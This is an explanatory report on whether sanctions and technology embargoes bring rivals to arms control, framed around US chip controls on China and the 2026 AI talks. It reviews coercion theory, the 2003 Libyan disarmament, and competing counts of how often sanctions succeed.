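# Do Sanctions and Technology Embargoes Bring Rivals to Arms Control?

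## What counts as pressure, and what counts as success

In arms control, rival states agree to limit their weapons or how they test, deploy and use them. While seeking such limits, governments have often put pressure on the same rival with trade sanctions, technology embargoes or weapons programs of their own. Diplomats and scholars have debated since the early Cold War whether this pressure makes a rival more or less likely to agree.

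The argument now extends to artificial intelligence. The United States restricts China's access to the most advanced AI chips while the two governments hold talks on AI risks. In September 2026 they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). On November 16 the US Commerce Department announced tighter chip controls, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Three days later, President Donald Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen.

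Observers disagree about whether the controls help the talks. Chris McGuire, who led AI policy toward China on Joe Biden's National Security Council, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will accept serious limits only once tighter controls have put it much further behind. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA Group expects such a strategy to make technical safety talks "harder, not easier", in a post quoted in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

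### The vocabulary

A sanction is a restriction on trade, finance or travel that a government imposes to punish another state or change its policy. In 1986, for example, the US Congress barred new American investment in South Africa in an effort to end apartheid. A secondary sanction penalizes outsiders who deal with the target. A bank in Seoul may lose its access to the American financial system for handling payments for Iranian oil, even if it broke no Korean law.

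An export control bars or licenses the sale of particular goods or technology abroad. For example, the best AI chip that Chinese firms may buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and only under license, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An embargo is a broad set of such bans, like the American ban on arms sales to China. Regulators have a single list of countries under arms embargoes, including China, and the chip rules use the same list. The license requirement also covers subsidiaries anywhere in the world if their parent company is headquartered in a listed country, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

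Deterrence uses threats to try to keep a state from starting something, while compellence uses threats or ongoing pain to make it change what it is already doing. John F. Kennedy was attempting deterrence in September 1962 when he warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. By late October the missiles were there, and Kennedy was trying to compel Moscow to remove them, with American warships surrounding the island. Pressure for arms control is mostly compellence, since the rival usually has the weapons already or is well on the way to getting them.

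Arms control agreements vary widely in how much they restrict the parties. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline, which required neither to give up any weapons or tests. That same year they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which ended their nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, a kind of testing that both rivals had used heavily. The US–China channel for AI incidents is like the hotline, so it isn't evidence that either government will accept limits on what it builds.

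Leverage is the harm one side can inflict on the other, or relieve, relative to what the other side values in the dispute. What the other side values matters as much as the harm. Despite the H200's performance, Bessent reported "a paucity of orders" for the chip from China, which is trying to build up its own chip industry. Offering a good gives little leverage if the target has decided to do without it, however badly its engineers might want it.

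Resolve is the willingness to accept losses rather than give way. Finland was far weaker than the Soviet Union in 1939 but went to war rather than hand over territory. In *The Art of Coercion* (2025), the political scientist Reid Pauly cites that war as a case of a weak state fighting to avoid a reputation for giving in. The coercer needs resolve too, because export controls reduce the exporting country's sales and its companies will press to have them relaxed.

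Assurance is a target's reason to believe that complying will end the pressure. Iraq had little assurance in the 1990s. It destroyed its banned weapons programs and let in inspectors, though it never fully accounted for its past work, and its leaders came to believe that nothing they did would end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Pauly focuses on this difficulty in the book, particularly on what he calls the assurance dilemma, a trade-off between making a threat believable and making the promise to withhold it believable.

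Reassurance is a broader signal that a state means its rival no wider harm, whether or not there is a threat. A nonaggression pact is the standard example. A government that offers assurance, by contrast, does have a hostile plan and promises to drop it on stated terms.

### Denial is not a bargaining threat

Pauly finds that every coercive threat combines a punishment, a demand, and at least an implied assurance that the target will not be punished if it meets the demand. Without a demand, the target may still suffer, but it has no choice to make. In 2003, when a senior official in George W. Bush's administration was asked what Iran should learn from the invasion of Iraq, the official answered, "Take a number." The answer implied that Iran's turn would come, but it didn't tell Iran's leaders what they could do to avoid an attack.

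Pain without a stated demand can still have effects. Iran scaled back its work on a nuclear weapon that year, which Pauly attributes to fear of an American attack. But the concession was partial, as Iran moved the work underground and into forms it could more easily deny. It then made tentative inquiries about what a deal would bring.

Denial here means withholding goods or technology to keep a rival weaker, without offering to restore them in return for a concession. (Military writers use the word differently, for a threat to make an attack fail.) A state that only wants its rival weaker has made no demand that the rival could meet, so it may succeed in making the rival slower and poorer without getting any nearer to an agreement. A restriction is denial rather than bargaining if nobody in the government that imposed it can say what the rival would have to do to get it lifted.

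By that standard the American chip controls are mostly denial. The United States bans sales of its best AI chips to China to keep an edge in the technology, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). In its summary of the November rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that the purpose was to stop buyers from evading existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. BIS named nothing that Beijing could do in exchange for relief. Bessent, back from Shenzhen, said that the two presidents' agreement to keep humans involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". On his account, the controls did not bring about the agreement and will not be loosened because of it. The timing might still suggest that the controls are meant as pressure, since Trump has also threatened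 or imposed technology restrictions before earlier high-level meetings with China.

McGuire proposes tightening controls as far as possible and keeping them out of the talks, so that Beijing could not win chips by agreeing to anything. McGuire puts the American lead at about eight months and thinks tighter controls could stretch it to eighteen or twenty-four. If China were that far behind, McGuire argues, it would fear American AI and so see value in an agreement that put even modest limits on it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) similarly argues that engagement with China on safety goes best when the United States has a large lead. Anthropic competes with the Chinese AI labs that the controls hold back, so it stands to gain from the policy it recommends.

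This reasoning fits an arms buildup better than a sanction. Under the deal, the weaker side gets a limit on the stronger side's weapons. That can work without any offer to restore trade, but it requires the United States to negotiate limits on its own AI systems once it is far ahead, when it would have the least reason to. McGuire's plan depends on that step, but McGuire says little about it.

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening its export controls in return for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory. Diplomats call this linkage, which means making progress on one issue depend on concessions on another. Scott Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, supports narrow talks on extreme risks but rejects any trade of "chips for safety". Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the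 best bargaining chip* (2026) cautions that controls on chips and hardware will not on their own stop China from developing advanced AI.

A control's function can also change while it is in force. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, and then reversed itself. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes how the administration presented the reversal as a bargaining chip with China, so a control meant to deny China technology became something to trade. Rhodium also read the reversal as an implicit admission that China's own pressure, through licenses for critical raw materials and antimonopoly investigations, had worked. If so, the United States was both coercer and target in that exchange.

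### Three tests of success

Pressure may lead to talks, to an agreement, or to lasting restraint, and a policy can achieve one of these without the others. The test for each is whether it would have happened without the pressure. Pauly uses this test to define successful coercion as a change that the target would not have made if nobody had threatened it. The answer is never certain, but the best evidence is private records of what leaders feared. If there are none, it helps to know whether the target changed its behavior soon after the pressure rose, and whether it had not changed under equal pressure before.

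Starting talks is the easiest test of success to meet and to misread. The rival may have wanted to talk all along. McGuire writes that China had long sought a dialogue on AI safety, so it is hard to credit chip controls with producing one. Bessent makes a narrower claim, that the Chinese would not be "having the same discussions" if they were ahead. Pressure can also lead a rival to join talks in order to discuss the pressure itself. When American and Chinese officials met on AI in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted the export controls lifted.

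Judging whether pressure produced an agreement means asking what would have happened without it, given everything else going on at the time. Lifting sanctions that were imposed to get the deal counts as part of the pressure, but if the coercer also provided aid or fuel, that deserves some of the credit. A shared scare can also lead to an agreement. McGuire points out that American and Soviet negotiators had produced nothing of substance before the Cuban missile crisis, then reached the hotline and test ban agreements within a year of it. Pressure may also have delayed an agreement, which is roughly what Triolo fears for AI. The size of the concession matters as well. Pauly counts a partial concession as a success, which is reasonable for testing a theory of threats but generous for judging whether a weapons program stopped.

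Lasting restraint means that the target keeps holding back after the agreement is signed and the pressure has eased. South Africa shows how misleading it can be to look only at outcomes. It built a secret nuclear arsenal while under international pressure, then dismantled it and never rebuilt it, so a simple tally of sanctions and results would count the case as a success. But Pauly concludes from the government's own documents that the pressure over its nuclear program failed, and that the country's white leaders gave up the bombs because they did not want a Black-majority government to inherit them.

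The coercer may also undermine a bargain. Libya agreed in 2003 to abandon its nuclear program, and eight years later American and British air power helped topple Muammar Qaddafi. Libya's disarmament held, but the intervention may have made later targets of pressure less willing to trust American promises.

A hypothetical case shows how pressure can meet one test of success and fail another. A large country wants its small neighbor to stop developing long-range missiles, so it freezes the neighbor's foreign bank accounts. Four months later the neighbor asks for talks, which it had refused for years. It signs a one-year pause in flight tests, and the large country releases the money. The neighbor's engineers keep building missiles throughout the pause, and in the thirteenth month they launch five. The freeze very probably caused the talks, and it produced a limited agreement but no lasting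 restraint. The neighbor ended up with its money back and more missiles than before. If the engineers needed a year without flight tests anyway to redesign a faulty engine, then the neighbor gave up nothing by pausing, and even the agreement is weak evidence that the freeze worked.

### The cases

Six episodes bear most directly on the question, because in each the United States put pressure on a rival whose weapons or weapons exports it also wanted to limit by agreement. Two concern the Soviet Union: the technology embargo that Western governments coordinated through a committee called CoCom from 1949 to 1994, and the missile deployments and arms buildup that preceded the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces. One concerns American sanctions on Chinese missile and nuclear exports in the 1990s. Two concern North Korea, first over money frozen at Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau,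 and then over the "maximum pressure" campaign before the summits in Singapore and Hanoi. The sixth concerns the sanctions that preceded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. These episodes cover a wide range of tools, and CoCom is the nearest precedent for the chip controls. In most of them, however, a strong state put pressure on a much weaker one. The Soviet Union matched the United States in nuclear arms but never in wealth, and China in the 1990s was far poorer than it is now, when it supplies American factories with critical raw materials. Six famous episodes also cannot show how often pressure works, since Pauly counts at least twenty-one occasions on which states threatened sanctions or force over nuclear proliferation alone.

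## Why threats produce or fail to produce concessions

The United States was much stronger than its target in most of these cases, yet strong states have a poor record with threats. The counts Pauly cites put the success rate of American threats between 18 and 31 percent. Some targets don't believe the threat, or think they can bear the pain. It is harder to explain why a government that believes the threat and fears the pain still refuses.

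### The promise inside a threat

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguished coercion from brute force. Brute force can accomplish only what needs no cooperation from the other side, such as seizing a harbor. Coercion means threatening the owner with a harm the owner wants to avoid, and the owner then decides whether to hand over the harbor. Arms control needs a great deal of cooperation, since a rival has to declare its weapons, admit inspectors and keep to the limits for years.

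"Coercion requires finding a bargain," Schelling writes. The target must expect to lose less by conceding than by suffering the threatened penalty, and the coercer must prefer getting the concession to making the target suffer.

Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, explains why compellence is harder than deterrence. A state that wants to deter an attack can lay a minefield and wait. To compel a retreat, it usually has to start hurting the other side and continue until the other side moves, so it must choose a kind of pressure it can sustain. It also has to set a deadline close enough to give the target a reason to act but distant enough to let it comply. How much to demand is also harder to convey, because "go back" doesn't tell the target how far to retreat, while "stop where you are" is clear.

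In June 1945, French troops were occupying part of northern Italy against Allied plans, and Charles de Gaulle's government meant to annex it. Harry Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley. The army depended completely on those supplies, and the threat worked. Truman's demand was clear, and it was easy to see whether the French had met it. Stopping the supplies did the United States little harm, and Truman had no reason to withhold them from an ally once its troops had left. Few embargoes against hostile states have all these advantages.

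The promise not to punish a target that complies is also harder to believe in compellence than in deterrence. Schelling points out that "One more step and I shoot" deters an intruder only if the intruder also hears "And if you stop I won't". His own threat to get angry with one child lost its force when another pointed out that he was already angry. In deterrence, the guard shows that the promise is good by not firing while the intruder stays put. In compellence, the target has to act before it can find out whether the promise is good, and if it moves back a mile, the coercer may demand a second. Schelling thought that little except a long record of keeping one's word could settle this doubt in advance.

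### George's conditions

The political scientist Alexander George used historical cases to study coercive diplomacy, which he defined as the use of threats to make an opponent stop or undo something, with as little force as possible. In the 1994 edition of *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, George and William Simons concluded that three of the opponent's beliefs matter most: that the coercer cares more about the dispute than the opponent does, that the opponent has to comply soon, and that the coercer may otherwise escalate to a level the opponent cannot accept. Clear terms of settlement and support for the policy at home and among allies also help.

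The coercer has some control over the first of these beliefs because it chooses the demand. It may well care more than its rival does if it demands an end to missile exports, but the rival will almost certainly care more if the demand is to scrap every missile it owns. George's conditions are difficult to apply because outsiders can seldom measure motivation until the target has given in or refused, and by then they may be tempted to infer the motivation from the result.

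### Why stronger coercers may fail more often

The political scientist James Fearon asked in a 1995 article why states fight when war harms both sides. If both could foresee the outcome, they could agree to it in advance and avoid the harm. Part of his answer was that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to exaggerate both. The other main obstacle is a commitment problem. A state may refuse a deal that looks fair today because the deal would weaken it and leave its rival free to demand more.

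Because a bluffer can make the same verbal threat, a government that wants its rival to believe it needs a costly signal, meaning one that a bluffer would be unwilling to send. It can spend money up front by moving troops, or make a public pledge that would be humiliating to abandon. Signals of restraint work the same way. A president who never meant to lift sanctions would be unlikely to fight the legislature for the power to do so.

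The Soviet talks with Finland in 1939 show how private information can complicate coercive bargaining. Sechser writes in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that Soviet negotiators pointed at a map and repeatedly asked the Finns, "would you perhaps give up this island?" The Finns saw that the Soviets were probing for their limit and refused to cooperate. Stalin, sure that Finland would not dare to fight, barely reduced his demands. The war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and Finland ceded more land than Stalin had first asked for.

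Sechser builds on Fearon to model such a crisis. One state, the coercer, demands a share of something worth 1 that another state, the target, holds. If the target refuses, they fight, the winner takes everything, and both suffer damage. A target with a 50 percent chance of losing, and damage worth 0.1, expects to end a war with 0.4. It will therefore hand over anything up to 0.6. A coercer that knew these numbers would demand exactly 0.6, and there would be no war.

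Now suppose the coercer doesn't know the target's costs. A tough target has war costs of 0.1 and a weak one 0.2, so either would accept a demand of 0.6, but only a weak target would accept 0.7. If the coercer's own war costs are 0.2 and it puts the chance of facing a tough target at 30 percent, demanding 0.7 would get it 0.58 on average. It therefore demands 0.6, which it is certain to get.

If the same coercer has a stronger army, it wins 60 percent of the time and loses only 0.1 by fighting, while the war costs of the two kinds of target rise to 0.15 and 0.3. The safe demand becomes 0.75 and the risky one 0.9. The risky demand now yields 0.78 on average, more than the safe one, so the coercer makes it and the target refuses 30 percent of the time. The stronger state gets more on average but fails more often, because its strength makes the larger demand worth the risk.

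The prospect of a second dispute makes weak targets harder to coerce. If a weak target gives in at once, it reveals that it is weak and will face another large demand next time. It can appear tough by resisting. In the example, if both sides value the likely second dispute half as much as the first, the most a weak target will concede falls from 0.9 to about 0.83.

Sechser also concludes that coercers ask less of targets they believe to be tough, and so succeed with them more often. The historical record of successful threats may therefore contain many small demands on stubborn opponents. The model's application to arms control is limited because the target can't make a counteroffer, there are no third parties, and war is the only punishment. Sechser leaves open whether the same results hold for economic sanctions, where the coercer can keep up moderate pain for decades.

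Scholars disagree about what else makes weak states defy strong ones. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) stresses the target's fear of gaining a reputation for giving in, which a strong coercer has trouble gauging. It proposes a smaller demand or a side payment to make up for the lost reputation. Pauly objects that a payment does nothing for a target that expects punishment whether it complies or not. A government that thinks it is about to be attacked anyway has little reason to worry about its reputation in the next crisis.

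### Four ways to fail

Pauly sorts explanations for failed coercion into four kinds. The threat may be weak because the target thinks it is a bluff or can bear the pain. The target may face the kind of commitment problem Fearon describes, in which conceding leaves it with less power or a worse reputation later. The demand may be excessive, as when a coercer insists that a ruler give up power. Or the coercer's assurance that it will not punish a target that complies may be weak, as it was for Iraq in the 1990s.

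A simple inequality puts the four together. It is a simplification made for illustration, and none of these scholars uses it. Let C be the pain that the coercer can inflict, t the chance that the target suffers it after refusing, and a the chance that it suffers it after complying. V is the value to the target of what it would give up, D is the weakness that conceding would bring later, and B is any benefit on offer. A target that refuses expects to lose tC. If it complies it expects to lose aC, V and D, and to gain B. It does better by conceding if

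(t − a)C + B > V + D

Suppose sanctions would do 10 units of harm to the target, which values its weapons program at 6. It is offered no benefit for complying and does not fear that conceding would weaken it later. It thinks there is an 80 percent chance of sanctions if it refuses and a 10 percent chance if it complies. Complying therefore reduces the expected harm from sanctions by 0.7 × 10, or 7, which is more than the program is worth to the target, so it concedes.

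Now the coercer tries to remove all doubt about its threat by having its legislature write the sanctions into law. The target is certain that it will suffer if it refuses. But it also knows that the legislature dislikes it and may never repeal the law, so it puts the chance of suffering after compliance at 50 percent. The left side falls to 0.5 × 10, or 5, and the target defies. The law has made the threat more believable but less effective, which is an example of the assurance dilemma.

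More pain can sometimes make up for poor assurance. If the sanctions in the second case cost the target 20 instead of 10, the left side would be 10 and the target would give in. That may be why Iran made its partial concessions in 2003 with very little assurance. Pauly acknowledges that the theory of the assurance dilemma largely fails to explain those concessions. But if a equals t, as it does in pure denial, even enormous pain gives the target no reason to concede.

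The inequality also distinguishes the two remedies in the dispute over reputation. Suppose conceding in the first case would weaken the target later, a loss of 2. The target would refuse, because 7 is less than 8, but a side payment of 2 would persuade it to concede. In practice nobody can measure these quantities, which are beliefs held by leaders who may disagree with one another. The target's decision also depends on its own estimate of the coercer's promise, which it may think worthless even if the coercer thinks it perfectly good.

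### Why a coercer would punish a target that complied

Punishing a target usually hurts the coercer too, so many theorists assumed that a coercer would stop once it got its way. Pauly gives several reasons to doubt this. Some coercers are insincere, as Japan was when it went on negotiating with the United States in 1941 after deciding on war. Others want to make an example of the target. In 1975, after Cambodia had seized the American merchant ship Mayaguez, Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes even after the crew's release had been secured, to show others the consequences of such behavior.

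A sincere coercer may have difficulty too, which Pauly traces to three sources. One is entangled demands, where the same punishment serves several purposes. South Africa's white government faced sanctions over both its nuclear program and apartheid. Its leaders concluded that a nuclear concession would bring no relief as long as apartheid lasted, so they had no reason to make one. The coercer can address this by attaching a separate punishment to each demand, so that a partial concession brings some relief. It must usually decide which demand matters most, and the groups that care about the others will object.

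Having many coercers can also make a target doubt that sanctions will end if it concedes. A government that wants its sanctions to hurt recruits allies, banks and its own legislature, and each may gain a say in when the sanctions end. In 2017, for example, the US Congress restricted the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia. A target will therefore want to know that it is dealing with whoever makes the final decision. The coercer can address this by winning over potential spoilers (those who would punish the target despite a deal), taking away their veto, or keeping them out of the talks. But the target may see a threat with fewer backers as weaker.

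Finally, a threat can fail because of what a concession would reveal. If a government admits to a larger secret weapons program than its rival suspected, the rival may be alarmed enough to drop the deal and attack, or to make new demands. Iraq in the 1990s tended to admit only what it thought its opponents already knew. Pauly argues that the coercer should therefore share its intelligence with the target. A government that has seen the evidence against it knows that a confession will add little. But sharing may expose the informants who supplied the evidence, or show the target which secrets are still safe.

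### An experiment on power and restraint

These influences are hard to separate in historical cases because powerful states differ from weak ones in many ways. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tried to isolate two of them with a survey experiment in March 2018. They presented a nationally representative sample of 1,028 American adults with a fictional crisis set in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognize Chinese sovereignty over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu. China promises peaceful relations if Washington agrees and threatens to harass American forces in the East China Sea if it refuses.

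The researchers randomly varied two details. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Some read that China had kept to a 2020 deal dividing another island chain with Vietnam, and others that it had since pressed Vietnam for more. All respondents then estimated how likely China was to contest the American military presence if the United States refused the demand, and how likely it was to do so even if the United States gave in. They also chose a response on a four-step scale from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs.

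Chinese superiority made the threat more believable, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and the assurance less believable, by about 0.2 points. A record of restraint toward Vietnam raised belief in the assurance by about 0.34 points, had no detectable effect on belief in the threat, and made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist. So a coercer may be able to improve its assurance without weakening its threat, which is more hopeful than the assurance dilemma suggests.

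But Chinese power also reduced resistance, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that strength is a handicap overall. Cebul and colleagues point out that the typical respondent thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat, which left room for power to make the threat more credible. Where a target already expects the threat to be carried out, extra power might mostly weaken the assurance. That is plausible for a country like North Korea facing the United States, but the experiment did not test it.

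The respondents were also ordinary citizens with nothing at stake, and they learned about China's record from a short, neutral passage. A real government would have its own suspicions about why a rival had behaved well. The experiment is good evidence that people reason about threats and promises separately, but much weaker evidence of how much a good record would influence a leader who fears being overthrown.

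### Libya in 2003

Muammar Qaddafi had sought nuclear weapons since about 1970, and on December 19, 2003, Libya announced that it would give up the effort. American forces had captured Saddam Hussein in Iraq days before. Dick Cheney, the US vice president, emphasized the timing during the 2004 election campaign, saying that Qaddafi went public "five days after we dug Saddam out of his hole". On this view, the invasion of Iraq frightened Qaddafi into disarming, and a sufficiently believable threat is enough to win concessions.

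Libya's longer history does not fit that view well. American bombers struck the country in 1986 and hit one of Qaddafi's homes, but the nuclear program continued. Pauly argues that pressure failed in those years because Washington demanded too much, as it wanted Qaddafi gone and he knew it. American threats became even more believable after the attacks of September 11, 2001, yet around the end of that year Libya agreed to pay $100 million to $200 million for a complete uranium enrichment plant from A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who ran a black market in nuclear technology.

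The demand changed first. In 1998 the United States and Britain offered to lift United Nations sanctions if Libya handed over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. American sanctions would remain until Libya dealt with its weapons programs. Libya surrendered the suspects in 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions. Settling Lockerbie made it politically possible for Washington to stop seeking Qaddafi's overthrow and showed Libya that a concession could bring relief.

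Qaddafi's son Seif approached British intelligence about the weapons in early 2003, and talks began in March, before the invasion of Iraq. Seif later said his father "suspected an ambush", in which the West would disarm him and give nothing in return. The Libyans asked for a nonaggression pact. The Americans and British at first replied that Libya had to disarm before they would guarantee anything, and the talks made little progress through the summer.

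The two governments kept out those likely to derail the talks. The CIA and British intelligence ran the negotiations, and John Bolton, a senior State Department official who favored a harder line, learned of the deal only after Libya had announced it. Israel did not know either. In October, the Americans and British intercepted the BBC China, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Bolton wanted to announce the seizure at a press conference, but the negotiators showed the evidence privately to Libya's intelligence chief, and within two weeks Libya let in a team of inspectors.

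The Libyans still held back much of the nuclear program on that visit. In November the CIA gave them a recording of Khan discussing the enrichment plant with the head of their program. On the next visit, from December 1 to 12, the Libyans handed over designs for a nuclear warhead.

Libya had revealed its most sensitive secrets before Saddam's capture, and the capture nearly stopped the deal. Qaddafi suggested postponing the announcement and asked for assurances that the Americans would not come after him next. In a half-hour phone call, the British prime minister, Tony Blair, promised him a positive response if he was open about the weapons and gave them up. Qaddafi then went ahead. Pauly concludes that assurance closed the deal. Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock had already argued in a 2005–06 article that pressure worked on Libya only when the Americans combined it with limited aims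 and reciprocal steps. Cebul and colleagues cite them on Qaddafi's repeated requests for a promise that Washington would not seek regime change.

This evidence refutes Cheney's five-day story, but it is weaker evidence against the broader claim that fear of invasion helped. Seif's approach came before the war, but American troops were already gathering around Iraq, and Libyan officials must have known it. The Americans could have used the BBC China evidence against Qaddafi in public, and their decision not to may have reassured him that they wanted a deal. But the evidence also showed him that spies had penetrated Khan's network, so the bomb program had little chance of finishing in secret and was worth less to him.

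The sources have weaknesses. Most of the inside account comes from Qaddafi's son and from American and British officials who took pride in the deal. Libya's own records may not have survived the 2011 civil war. Pauly concedes that there is less direct evidence of how Libyan leaders understood the effort to keep spoilers out. The safest reading is that sanctions and fear gave Qaddafi a reason to bargain, but that he would not have completed the deal without assurance.

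Libya's economy gave Qaddafi another reason to make a deal. Sanctions had left the oil industry so short of investment that in 2003 it produced half as much as at its peak in the 1970s. Unemployment was 25 percent. Qaddafi had survived a coup attempt in 1993, and during that decade he let some advisers explore opening up the economy. By 2003 some people close to him wanted the benefits a deal would bring.

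### What Qaddafi's overthrow taught others

The United States kept its side of the bargain at first, lifting most sanctions and restoring full diplomatic relations in 2006. That year, Britain and Libya signed a letter promising not to use force against each other. When Libyans rose against Qaddafi in 2011, Britain broke that promise by joining the United States and other NATO members in bombing his forces. Rebels killed him that October.

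According to the memoirs and interviews that Pauly collected, the 2003 deal played almost no part in the American decision. Barack Obama and his advisers were debating how to prevent a massacre. Obama recalled that a few younger staff members worried that an attack might convince countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons, but the discussion moved on. The assurance could fail without anyone acting in bad faith, because the officials who gave it had left office and their successors were dealing with a different emergency.

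Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said the Americans had offered Libya security guarantees as a trick to disarm it and then attack it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, complained of an American habit of "backpedaling on its commitments". Iran still signed a nuclear deal in 2015, so Qaddafi's overthrow did not make every later assurance worthless. But it probably made rulers harder to reassure, especially those who, like Qaddafi, feared for their own lives more than for their countries' trade.

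### What to look for in the cases

Together the theories suggest six conditions to check in each case, and these can work against one another. A bigger coalition adds leverage but also potential spoilers, and a smaller demand is easier to win but leaves the rival with more of its weapons. The last condition, that a deal has backers among those who make the decision, comes from the Libyan case more than from the formal models, which treat each government as a single person. In practice, pressure rarely hurts all of a target's leaders equally.

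| Condition | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Leverage | The pressure hurt something the target's leaders valued, and they had no easy substitute or supplier. |
| Balance of resolve | The coercer was willing to bear the costs of the dispute for at least as long as the target. |
| A limited demand | The target knew what it had to do, and could do it without giving up its hold on power or its basic security. |
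| Assurance | The target had reason to expect relief if it complied, such as earlier promises kept or sanctions tied to a single issue. |
| Control over spoilers | The negotiators could deliver the relief despite legislatures, allies, rival officials and the next government. |
| A domestic opening in the target | People with influence over the decision stood to gain from a deal, or a new leader or economic trouble had made one attractive. |

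## How often economic sanctions win concessions

Libya's disarmament helps show how pressure can lead to a deal, but not how often it does. Scholars have tried to measure this by compiling lists of sanctions and counting the successes. The success rates they report range from about 5 to 56 percent. Pauly collects similar counts for military threats, with success rates from 18 to 36 percent.

### The first count and the recount

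For many years the standard list of sanctions cases was in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (first published in 1985), by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. The 1990 edition covers 115 cases since 1914. It scores each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning government achieved its aims, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, then counts the case as a success if the two scores multiply to 9 or more. A "somewhat successful result" (3) to which sanctions made a "modest contribution" (3) therefore counts as a success, while a complete victory (4) with a minor contribution (2) does not. By this rule, sanctions succeeded in 40 cases, or 34 percent.

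The political scientist Robert Pape reexamined the 40 successes in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, sanctions were threatened or imposed before the concession, and nothing else explained the concession better. Five of the 40 met all three conditions, a success rate of about 4 percent across all 115 cases.

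Pape judged that force decided 18 of the others. In six, the target lost a war: Germany and Japan in 1945, Hyderabad, Biafra, Uganda, Nicaragua and Argentina. In seven, it yielded to a military threat: Germany in 1918, Yugoslavia in 1921, Greece in 1925, Britain and France at Suez in 1956, the Dominican Republic, Rhodesia and Suriname. In five, an American-backed coup removed the government: Iran, Laos, Brazil, South Vietnam and Chile. Pape found no real concession in eight more cases. Egypt, for example, never accepted international control of the Suez Canal, and the Arab oil embargo of 1973 did not change American or Dutch policy toward Israel. Another six were ordinary trade disputes, and in the last three he could not tell what caused the outcome.

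Some of these corrections are hard to dispute. The League of Nations never imposed sanctions on Greece in 1925; it chose a naval demonstration instead. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions did best when the aim was to destabilize a government, with 11 successes, a rate of 52 percent. But nine of those 11 are among the wars, military threats and coups on Pape's list.

But Pape's method could only lower the success rate, because it rechecked only the successes. It also favors force in mixed cases. If a target gave in long after the sanctions began but soon after a military threat, Pape credits the threat unless the target's leaders said otherwise at the time. That suits Pape's question, which was whether sanctions achieve much on their own. Pape deliberately left aside whether they make force more effective. Elliott disputed the recount, and Pape defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions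 Still Do Not Work*.

### Larger lists

Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005*, described a much longer list, known as TIES. It has 1,412 cases, including 567 in which a government threatened sanctions but never imposed them. The target gave in, wholly or partly, in 384 cases. Adding negotiated settlements raises the number of successes to 576. In another 388 cases, the dispute was still going on or the researchers could not establish the outcome. If these count as failures, the success rate is 27 percent without settlements and 41 percent with them. Excluding these 388 cases raises the rates to 37.5 and 56 percent. The highest rate is about twice the lowest, and the difference comes from two choices that reasonable people could make either way.

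The Global Sanctions Database is newer and covers only sanctions that governments imposed. In *Economic Sanctions*, Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) sorted the 1,547 cases in its fourth release, which covers 1950 to 2023, by the goals that governments announced. The most common goal, in 455 cases, was defending human rights. About 40 percent of those cases ended in total or partial success, 5 percent in a negotiated settlement and 15 percent in failure, while 40 percent are still in force. Among goals unrelated to security, changing a specific policy had the highest failure rate. Sanctions to prevent a war did better than sanctions to end one, and attempts to destabilize a government often failed.

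These outcomes in the database come from public documents and the sanctioning governments' own announcements. Felbermayr and colleagues advise caution about declarations that end sanctions after many years, because a government's aims may have changed by then. A government that has grown tired of a sanction also has a reason to call it a success when lifting it.

| List | Period | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
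|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott | 1914–1990 | 115 | A product of 9 or more from the marks for outcome and contribution | 34% |
| Pape's recount | 1914–1990 | The same 115 | A significant concession that nothing else explains better | 4–5% |
| TIES, strict definition | 1945–2005 | 1,412, with threats | The target gives in wholly or partly | 27%, or 37.5% of known outcomes |
| TIES, broad definition | 1945–2005 | 1,412, with threats | The target gives in or negotiates a settlement | 41%, or 56% of known outcomes |
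| Global Sanctions Database, human rights only | 1950–2023 | 455 | Total or partial success, largely by the sanctioning government's own account | About 40%, or two-thirds of finished cases |

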